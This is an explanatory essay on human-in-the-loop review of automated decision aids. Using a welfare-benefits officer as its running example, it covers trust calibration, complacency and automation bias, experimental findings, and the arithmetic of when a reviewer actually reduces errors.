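# Keeping or removing the human in the loop once operators no longer question an automated decision aid

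## What is a human in the loop for, and what is calibrated trust?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an automated system's output before it takes effect. Suppose a welfare department uses a computer system that checks each benefit claim against income and residence records and recommends paying or refusing it. An officer then approves or overturns each recommendation. She reviews 200 claims a day, a little over two minutes each, and the system is wrong on four of them. In her first month she reads the files closely and catches some of the four. A year later, after seeing the system be right many thousands of times, she approves all 200 recommendations. The department can still report that an officer decides every claim, but her review no longer helps claimants who are wrongly refused.

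Her approval has become nominal review, meaning that she can overturn the system but almost never does, whether it is right or wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, names social welfare benefits, along with policing and immigration, among the areas where excessive reliance on automated systems has become a bigger problem as the systems have grown more sophisticated. People disagree about what a department in this position should do, partly because they use a few words loosely, above all "loop" and "trust".

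### In, on and out of the loop

The benefits system is a decision aid, meaning it recommends or prepares a decision that a person may accept or overturn. An operator is anyone who works with or supervises such a system. The officer is also a reviewer, an operator whose task is to approve or overturn the system's outputs.

If payments and refusals instead go out automatically while she watches a dashboard and can halt the process, she is on the loop. If nobody approves or watches, people are out of the loop (some writers say "off" it). Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) draw much the same lines in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law treats these arrangements, but they define a human in the loop more broadly, as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They also think the phrase is misleading, because people affect an algorithmic system in many more ways than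 by taking part in individual decisions.

Full automation means the output takes effect without a person approving each case. A department can therefore automate fully and still employ someone "on the loop" who watches the totals and can switch the system off.

Engineers grade such arrangements by level of automation. SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, reproduces a scale on which the computer gives no help at level 1, recommends one course of action at level 4, and carries out its recommendation at level 5 if the human approves. The officer works at level 5. At level 6 the human has only a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the officer does nothing, a claim waits at level 5 but goes through at level 6. When an officer clicks "approve" by reflex, the arrangement is formally level 5, but claims go through as they would at level 6 or higher.

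A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The officer controls the choice of action, but the system also fetches the records and summarises them for her. If it has fetched the wrong person's income, the summary will match the wrong recommendation, and she won't be able to find the error from the screen alone. She would have to check a payslip or telephone the claimant within the two minutes she has.

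### Trust, and the act of relying

Much of the research on trust in machines uses the definition from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on psychology and the study of organisations. *Trust in automation* defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine.

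Trust in this sense is an attitude, and relying on the system is a behaviour. Lee and See connect the two with a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, because whether a person relies on a machine also depends on her workload, her confidence in her own ability, and the time and effort each alternative takes. The benefits officer may think the system is poor at self-employed claimants and approve its recommendations on them anyway, because checking one takes twenty minutes and her manager counts claims per day. Training on the system's weaknesses would do little for her, since she already knows them. A colleague may trust the system completely and still open every file because the rules require it. So a reviewer who approves nearly everything does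 not necessarily trust the system too much, and a department that wants to change her behaviour has to find out whether the cause is her beliefs or her working conditions.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They link overtrust to misuse and distrust to disuse, two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance that can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, while disuse is the rejection of automation that would have helped. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit. A benefits officer who recalculates every award by hand, and makes more mistakes than the system does, is also engaging in disuse. Making reviewers more suspicious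 is therefore not enough to calibrate their trust.

But trust that is calibrated only on average may not help a reviewer find errors. Suppose the officer knows that the system is right on 98 per cent of claims and trusts it to exactly that degree. She may still catch nothing, because she doesn't know which four of today's 200 claims it got wrong. Lee and See offer two further measures that address this. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the automation's capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or a particular moment (temporal specificity). An officer with high functional specificity accepts the system's check of a claimant's age without a second look but examines its estimate of irregular earnings. One with high temporal specificity becomes wary in the week after the benefit rules change. Reviewers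 need this kind of trust far more than an accurate opinion of the system as a whole.

For a reviewer, then, calibrated trust has to show in what she does: her reliance follows the system's actual reliability from case to case, so that she overturns wrong outputs more often than right ones. Two rates are enough to describe it. The catch rate, written c, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that she overturns. The false-override rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that she overturns. If she reverses three of the day's four wrong recommendations and two of the 196 right ones, c is 0.75 and f is about 0.01, and she can evidently tell the two kinds apart. When she approves everything, both rates are zero. A third officer might overturn every tenth claim regardless of its merits. That would look like diligence to an auditor who counted overrides, but c and f would both be about 0.1,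 and on an average day nineteen or twenty of the twenty claims she overturned would have been right to begin with. (Whether a given c and f make the final decisions better or worse depends also on how often the system errs.)

Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation: performance, which is what the automation has done and how reliably; process, which is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation; and purpose, which is what its designers built it to do. A benefits officer is badly placed to judge performance. If she approves a wrong refusal and the claimant does not appeal, she never learns of the error and may count the decision as a success, so her trust can rise for years on a track record she has only partly seen. She also won't know much about process unless someone has explained to her how the system weighs the records.

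### Complacency and automation bias

Writers often conflate two terms for how an operator fails to catch a machine's errors. Automation complacency is monitoring a system too little because the operator assumes that it works. Automation bias is following a system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a complacent officer doesn't open the file, while an officer with automation bias may open it, see a bank statement that contradicts the recommendation, and still follow the recommendation.

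Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, offer a way to separate automation bias from complacency in an experiment. They looked at the first failure after a long run of correct performance, and varied whether the system gave wrong advice or no advice. Wrong advice triggers automation bias because the operator can follow it, while missing advice reveals complacency because only someone who was already watching would notice the omission. In the benefits office, wrong advice would be a recommendation to refuse an eligible claimant, and missing advice would be a failure to flag a forged document.

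Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" for both, and distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, from errors of commission, where a person follows incorrect directions. The two vocabularies overlap heavily, which is likely to confuse readers who move between them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) observe in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that researchers had usually studied complacency and bias separately, and they propose a single explanation for both, based on attention.

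Two real cases show the difference, though neither is a pure example. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This case is closer to complacency. Kahn and colleagues recount the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters (the people who run local branches) for embezzlement. Those in charge trusted the system's figures over plentiful contrary evidence, and accepted that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. More monitoring might have saved the ship, but it is hard to see how it would have helped the sub-postmasters, given how much evidence the Post Office had already set aside.

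### What the reviewer may be there to do

Organisations put people in the loop for several reasons and seldom say which. Catching errors, the only job considered so far for the benefits officer, is one of them. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles a human might fill. They blame much bad regulation on the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they see that an algorithm lacks some human ability, add a human to supply it, and forget that the combination has problems of its own. Five functions matter most for the benefits officer.

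- She may catch errors, by overturning recommendations that are wrong on the facts or the rules.
- She may handle cases that the designers did not foresee, such as a claimant whose house has burned down with all his papers in it.
- She may answer for the decision: give reasons for it under her own name, and take the consequences if it was wrong.
- She may hear an objection. A claimant who thinks the refusal unjust can put the case to a person who has the power to change it.
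- She may stop the system, if refusals suddenly triple overnight or a software update has plainly gone wrong.

Losing the first of these functions need not mean losing the others, because they do not all depend on the officer's vigilance. A claimant who objects has already noticed the error and usually knows the facts better than the system did, so the officer only has to listen and have the time and authority to reopen the claim. Stopping the system requires someone to know that the totals look wrong, and an alarm on the refusal rate can alert them. An officer who has approved every recommendation for a year may still perform both functions well.

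The human's role in handling unforeseen cases is more easily lost. If the officer has to spot the burned-out claimant among 200 routine files, she can't help him once she stops reading them. She still can if he is able to ask for a person, or if the system passes on claims that it cannot classify.

Answering for the decision is the awkward purpose, because the officer's name stays on the refusal letter even if she never read the file. A department may find it convenient to have a name there. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways these arrangements fail. It argues that the failures are often outside the human's control and warns against making the human a scapegoat for them. In the benefits office, an officer who has two minutes per claim and works from a summary the system compiled cannot fairly be blamed for a wrong income figure. Blaming her protects the department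 more than the claimant, and it would be better to hold whoever set the time limit accountable.

### Four responses to nominal review

A department that finds its reviewers approving everything can keep them in place, usually while trying to get them to question the system again. Kahn and colleagues lean toward this option. They accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors, but think that properly calibrated human and technical fail-safes offer the best chance of reducing the risks.

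The department can automate fully, letting the recommendations take effect without the click. Where c and f are both close to zero, the click was changing almost no outcomes, so removing it will hardly change the number of wrong decisions. Removing it may change much else, such as who hears objections and whether the department still employs anyone who knows how to assess a claim.

The department can change the reviewer's job. The officer would stop approving routine claims and spend her day on appeals, claims the system cannot classify, or a small sample that she examines thoroughly. Or the department can withdraw the system and have officers decide claims themselves. That brings back the officers' own errors and delays, so it makes sense only if the system's uncaught errors are worse.

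A department might also mix automated and human decisions, paying automatically but requiring a person for every refusal. Crootof and colleagues decline to say whether humans or algorithms should decide, partly because they disagree. Price expects medical AI to do great good and doubts that physicians will often improve on it, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make mistakes with horrific consequences.

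The department may not be able to tell from its own records whether an officer is catching the system's errors. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time and she approves 98 per cent of its recommendations, she could be catching every error or none. To choose between the four responses, the department has to establish independently which recommendations in a set of claims were wrong, then check whether those are the ones she overturned.

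## Why do operators stop questioning a system that is usually right?

In her first month, the benefits officer read files closely. Each check took time and nearly all of them changed nothing, and over a year she gave them up. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this tends to happen in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more important its human operator may be. Designers automate the work they know how to specify, and the operator is left mostly with watching the machine and taking over when it fails, both of which people do poorly.

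### Four difficulties of supervising a machine

Bainbridge's argument runs together several difficulties that are worth keeping apart, since a cure for one may do nothing for another.

The supervisor may be unable to check the system's decisions. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person cannot confirm in real time that it followed its rules. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But organisations often bring in a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, which makes her judgement a weak test. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." High-frequency trading is an extreme case, because the system can make many more trades while a person works out what has gone wrong. The benefits officer faces a milder version of the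 problem, because she could check a payslip but not in two minutes.

Operators are also limited by how long they can pay attention. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. The officer sees one wrong recommendation in every fifty, and it looks much like the correct ones.

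Bainbridge discussed operators' attitudes only briefly, but later researchers have given them most of their effort. An operator who has watched a system succeed for long enough begins to assume that it will keep succeeding, and so stops checking it. Such an operator is usually busy with other work, but operators neglect a machine for that work mainly when they think it is reliable enough to leave alone, and they watch an unreliable one more closely. Limited attention alone therefore can't explain the neglect, because its effects would not depend on what the operator believed about the machine.

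Operators also stop questioning a system because they lose practice. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced after years of monitoring. Bainbridge thought the same holds for knowledge, which people retrieve easily only if they use it often and find out whether it worked. Classroom refreshers are a poor substitute. An officer who hasn't assessed a claim herself for a year has less basis for disagreeing with the system, so she defers to it more often and gets even less practice.

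### The early experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Across two experiments, forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at either 87.5 or about 56 per cent for some participants, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

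Participants with the alternating routine caught 82 per cent of its failures, while those with the constant routine caught 33 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whatever the routine's pattern of reliability, so the failures were not hard to see. They missed them when other work competed for their attention and the routine seemed consistent enough to leave alone. Much the same conditions exist in the benefits office.

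In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that prompted them about events and recommended responses. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants using it made errors of omission, missing 41 per cent of the events it failed to prompt them about, while those working without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Participants using the computer also made errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

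In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied why people follow a recommendation that the instruments contradict. They used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants could verify most diagnoses from two to four readings. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then showed for ten seconds, so the researchers could record who had checked. In earlier experiments with much the same task, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not looked at everything they needed to verify it, but a minority made the error even after checking properly.

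Manzey and colleagues found signs of three routes to a commission error. Some people did not finish checking, some saw the contradictory readings but discounted them, and some opened the right readings without taking them in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". A department that logs how many files its officers open would detect only the first kind of failure, because in the other two the officer still opens the files.

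Complacency and automation bias appeared even when the aid did less. Manzey and colleagues found both in participants using an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also listed what to do, and one that carried out the repair once the participant confirmed.

### Advice that does some of the deciding

These experiments do not show how a person uses an aid's advice. She might treat it as she would a colleague's opinion and still decide on the evidence, or the advice might push her toward a response more or less directly. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Automated Decision Aids*, using a simulated air traffic control task in which participants judged whether aircraft were on course to conflict. The aid was right either 75 or 95 per cent of the time.

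They fitted an evidence accumulation model to the results. In this kind of model, a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until the total for one reaches a threshold, and then responds. Researchers can use choices and response times together to estimate how quickly the evidence built up and what contributed to it. If the aid is an adviser, its output affects how the person processes what is on the screen. If it is a trigger, its output counts as evidence and moves her toward the threshold, regardless of what the aircraft are doing.

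Participants used the 75 per cent aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95 per cent aid, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, and those who did this most also tended to report more trust in it. So a reviewer of a highly reliable system may be right when she says she considers every case, even though part of her judgement comes directly from the recommendation. This model is inferred from participants' choices and response times, and other models might fit them too. More directly, the experiment found that participants who overcame wrong advice took longer to answer than people who reached the same answer without an aid. A manager who measures officers by claims per day therefore penalises them for each override.

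### Experts, and people who get feedback

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, whether they worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used a decision aid to deal with ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Compared with having no aid, the pilots responded correctly considerably more often when the aid was right but did worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A wrong aid harmed performance more if it recommended an action than if it only identified where the ice was.

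*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how experience helps. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
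| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers lost about 37 percentage points of accuracy and the inexperienced ones about 60. Experience helped a good deal, but when the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the experts' readings were still wrong too. The simulated product erred on 30 per cent of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages won't transfer to a real clinic. Even so, the readers needed only ten correct suggestions, plus whatever they assumed about AI products, to become this deferential.

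None of these people learned straight away whether they had been right, and such feedback might have corrected them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that feedback in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In their first experiment, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients, half labelled by an AI as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors chose whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless, because 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered whatever the label.

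The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. This may be partly because acting on the AI's labels made them look true. At those treatment rates, about 65 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and about 48 per cent of the others would have recovered, only because fewer of the others got the drug. A doctor who compared the two groups without allowing for that would think experience had confirmed the labels.

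But this can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered whether or not they took it. The doctors still rated the drug at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, when the right answer was zero for both. They gave the drug much more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw many more of those patients take it and recover, and they wrongly credited the drug.

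Vinas and colleagues point out that the doctors had only the label, the treatment and the outcome to judge by, and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors are normally expected to follow an official classification. Even so, they received far better feedback than the benefits officer, who gets mostly appeals.

### A trial of doctors trained to be wary

Unlike the older aids, chatbots let the user ask for reasons and argue with them, which ought to help. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.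 Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group they came from. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that about 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

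Because only half of the cases contained errors, the averages understate the errors' effect. If all six cases were equally hard and the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the second group would have got the leading diagnosis right in only about 62 per cent of the cases with errors. That is a large drop in accuracy for doctors who had just spent 20 hours learning to be critical. It also means that they were right in most of these cases even with wrong advice available, so they were still using their own judgement.

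One objection to the trial is that it demonstrates the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. A false laboratory result would also worsen a doctor's diagnosis without showing a bias toward laboratories. To establish automation bias in the sense used here, researchers would have to find that the physicians followed the chatbot instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. The physicians could have scored lower even if they honestly weighed all the evidence, including the bad advice. It would help to compare wrong advice from a machine with the same wrong advice from a colleague. It would also help to include a group with no advice, because the control group received correct advice and presumably benefited from it, so the gap between the two groups may reflect that benefit as well as harm from the wrong advice.

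Operators' failure to question an automated system may well reflect a general weakness in how people handle advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong, and labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or human experts. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about their research, the team concluded that the physicians "were not able to effectively filter inaccurate advice".

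The objection seems right about what Qazi and colleagues can claim, but it doesn't make human review more reliable. A reviewer who misses a wrong output has failed whether the machine's authority or the content of its output misled her. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Warning people about machines, which is roughly what the 20-hour course did, won't help much if they are just as credulous about advice from other people.

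### What happens when the system gets worse

One hopeful reading of the evidence so far is that nominal review corrects itself. Reviewers would relax while the system performs well, then notice and pay attention again if it deteriorates. People caught most failures when a system's reliability kept changing, and Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected how people used an aid more than a run of good performance did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of research on clinicians, cites studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw errors, although the system was still performing within expected bounds.

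In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. But they had set its recommendations by hand, so that it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

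Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the sound. The other half had to listen, commit to an answer and rate their confidence in it before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Psychologists call this second procedure a cognitive forcing technique, and the researchers expected it to help.

In the first block, physicians using the AI were right 81 per cent of the time, less often than the AI alone. By the last block they were right 58 per cent of the time. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in that block, so physicians were right exactly when they overturned it. Their catch rate was therefore also 58 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. In the second, third and fourth blocks, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than those in the judge-first group had done on their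 own a moment earlier.

Judging first showed no sign of a benefit. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52 per cent and the other group 65, but with 24 people in each group and wide differences between individuals, that is only weak evidence that the technique does harm. The judge-first group recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those answers did not decline significantly from block to block. The drop in their final scores therefore came from giving up correct answers when the AI disagreed, not from fatigue or the mismatched pictures.

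Most of the physicians did not notice that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked open questions afterwards, 6 of the 48 mentioned declining reliability, and 18 reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The judge-first group also lost confidence in their own first answers, although these were as accurate as before, and this happened before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system.

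People therefore become watchful again only if they can recognise a failure as the system's. In the flight simulation, participants could see a missed malfunction on a gauge. Physicians listening to heart sounds had no comparable check, and they never learned the true diagnosis during the experiment. A physician could see only that she and the AI disagreed, which meant that one of them was wrong, and she had a figure of 96 per cent to help her decide which. The benefits officer's position is much closer to the physician's than to that of the participant watching an engine.

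The study's limits could have made it either harder or easier for physicians to notice the decline than it would be in practice. Reliability collapsed within 40 trials, always in the same order, so physicians had little time to notice. A slower decline might have given them more time, but it might also have been harder to spot. The physicians had no patient to examine and no other test results, but they also had no queue of patients waiting.

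### When not checking is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argued that researchers had been too quick to treat sparse checking as a failing. An operator with several things to watch should look least often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Even if she divides her time perfectly, some failures will happen while she is looking elsewhere, so missing one doesn't prove she was complacent. Researchers can call her complacent only if they work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked and find that she looked less often.

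Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, k the time needed to check it, and L the harm from an uncaught error, expressed as an equivalent loss of working time. If a check always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when pL is greater than k. For the benefits officer, p is 0.02 and a thorough check takes 20 minutes, so checking a typical claim is worthwhile if an uncaught error does more harm than the loss of 1,000 minutes of her time, or about 17 hours. If the system improves until it errs on one claim in 500, that threshold rises to about 167 hours. As the system gets better, the sensible amount of checking falls, and past some point it is close to none. That point is relevant to the better-than-human threshold, which is part of the case for full automation. The officer could not thoroughly check all 200 of her daily claims anyway, because that would take about 67 hours.

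The objection has some force against the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants who caught a third of the failures also had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel, and nobody had established how they should ideally have divided their time. The group with the alternating routine had the same manual work and caught 82 per cent, which shows that closer watching was possible but not that it was worth the effort.

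Operators can also reasonably defer to a system after checking its answer. If a physician classifies 80 per cent of heart sounds correctly, an AI actually classifies 96 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 22 sounds in every 100. The AI will be right on about 19 of those and the physician on about 3, so it is reasonable for her to defer nearly every time. The physicians in the heart-sound study had been told to expect an AI of that accuracy, so it was reasonable for them to believe the AI in their first few disagreements.

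It became a mistake as the disagreements piled up. With an AI that is always wrong, the same physician would disagree on 80 of every 100 sounds, up from about 20. That rise is strong evidence that something has changed, and since her hearing was presumably no worse than half an hour earlier, the change was more likely in the AI. Physicians in the judge-first group had all of this information, and most still did not notice. The effort of checking doesn't excuse them either, because they had already checked.

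The objection also leaves out who bears the consequences. Checking a case takes up the officer's time and hurts her standing with her manager, while a wrong refusal harms the claimant. Checking rarely may therefore make sense for her and still fall far short of what the claimant's loss would justify. That is a reason to change her targets, but it isn't evidence that she misjudges the system.

### How to tell that calibration is lost

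If sparse checking can be rational, a low override rate proves very little. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), for example, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those, and were right 95.9 per cent of the time. In the 104 cases where they did not switch, they were right 31.7 per cent of the time.

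These clinicians gave way in four out of five cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, but they could still tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones fairly well. Rough estimates of c and f for these cases suggest that they overturned at least two-thirds of the wrong recommendations and at most about 16 per cent of the correct ones. An auditor therefore could not conclude from the rate of giving way alone that they had stopped thinking, and if a hospital had pressed them to override more often, their diagnoses would probably have been worse.

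People's stated trust is not much better as evidence. The clinicians' review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes that reliance may vary independently of stated trust. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, doctors' beliefs about the AI's reliability made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug. Similarly, the benefits officer might have reported suitable scepticism on a questionnaire the same morning she approved all 200 claims.

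Better evidence is whether the officer's checking changes with the risk of error. If she is still calibrated, she may check rarely, but she does so mostly where and when errors are likely, and she checks more once her own answers begin to differ from the system's. The physicians in the heart-sound study did not check more when their answers began to differ. An officer who doesn't check more when the system's accuracy falls has lost calibration, whatever her override rate was before.

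Establishing any of this takes more data than a department is likely to have. Suppose that the officer still examines one claim in twenty, chosen at random, and catches every error she finds there. Her catch rate is 0.05 and her false-override rate is zero, so she still provides a little protection. To distinguish her from a colleague who catches nothing, the department needs about 80 recommendations that it knows to be wrong. She would have less than a 2 per cent chance of catching none of them, so catching none would be evidence that her catch rate was below 0.05. At the system's error rate, though, finding 80 wrong recommendations means independently re-deciding about 4,000 claims, or a month of her work. Planting known errors among her files, a technique called a catch trial, would be quicker. Using appeals would take even less work, but they are a skewed sample because they come only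 from people who were refused and complained. Hardly anyone appeals against a payment that should never have been made.

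## When does adding a reviewer reduce errors?

If the department has established which recommendations were wrong, and so knows an officer's catch rate c and false-override rate f, it can work out whether her review reduces errors. That depends as much on how often the system errs as on how well she checks it.

### The condition for a yes-or-no decision

In a yes-or-no decision, overturning a wrong recommendation makes it right and overturning a right one makes it wrong. Without a reviewer, the error rate is p, the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong. With one, the remaining errors are the wrong recommendations she lets through, p(1 − c), and the right ones she spoils, (1 − p)f. The error rate with review is therefore

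p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Review reduces errors if this is smaller than p, which simplifies to pc > (1 − p)f, or

c/f > (1 − p)/p

If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, adding a reviewer reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. At the benefits system's error rate of 2 per cent, the threshold is 49 times, and at 1 per cent it is 99. An officer who overturns three of the day's four wrong recommendations and two of the 196 right ones is about 73 times as likely to overturn a wrong one, which is above the threshold of 49. She reduces the day's errors from four to three, though one more mistaken reversal would bring them back to four.

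Three invented cases, each with 10,000 decisions, show how much the system's error rate matters.

| p | c | f | Errors without review | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 100 | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The reviewer in the second row is twenty times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. Her trust is calibrated in the sense used here, but she still nearly doubles the number of errors because she reviews 99 right recommendations for every wrong one. The third row shows nominal review. At 200 claims a day, the department pays for 50 days of an officer's work and still has the same 100 errors.

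The inequality pc > (1 − p)f means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In the second row, 20 of her 119 overrides are right. A department that only wants to know whether review reduces errors can therefore re-decide a sample of the overrides and count how many were right, without estimating c. This is far less work than re-deciding 4,000 claims. The clinicians diagnosing ear images were right in only 33 of the 104 cases where they kept disagreeing with the AI. If the AI was right in more than 33 of the other 71 cases, accepting all its answers would have produced fewer errors.

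A reviewer might also ignore the recommendation and decide each case afresh. If she is right with probability h whether or not the system is right, then c is h and f is 1 − h, and the condition becomes h > 1 − p, which means she has to be more accurate than the system. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only by accepting most recommendations and overturning the few she has a particular reason to reject.

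### Unequal harms and the cost of reviewing

Not all errors do the same harm, and reviewing takes time. With L still the harm from an uncaught error and k the cost of a check, let M be the harm, in the same units, when the reviewer overturns a right recommendation. Review is worthwhile if

pcL > (1 − p)fM + k

Suppose a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful payment, and the system is wrong on 1 per cent of each kind of recommendation. When the officer reviews refusals, L is ten times M, so her review reduces harm if c/f exceeds 9.9, leaving aside her salary. When she reviews payments, L is a tenth of M, and c/f has to exceed 990. The reviewer in the second row of the table, with a ratio of 20, would therefore reduce harm by reviewing refusals but increase it by reviewing payments. This arithmetic gives the department a reason to pay automatically but require a person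 for every refusal.

Even when review reduces errors, the cost k can determine whether it is worthwhile. In the first row of the table, the reviewer removes 320 errors in 10,000 reviews, or one for every 31 claims she reads. Reading 31 claims takes her a little over an hour. The benefits officer who reduces errors from four a day to three spends a whole day on each error she removes.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for figures that a machine reads from financial documents. In the symbols used here, review is worthwhile if p > r + k/L, where r is the chance that a figure is still wrong after review. No single confidence cut-off therefore suits every figure, because a misread total may do far more harm than a misread reference number. The rule takes r as given, but r depends on the reviewer's c and f and on p itself.

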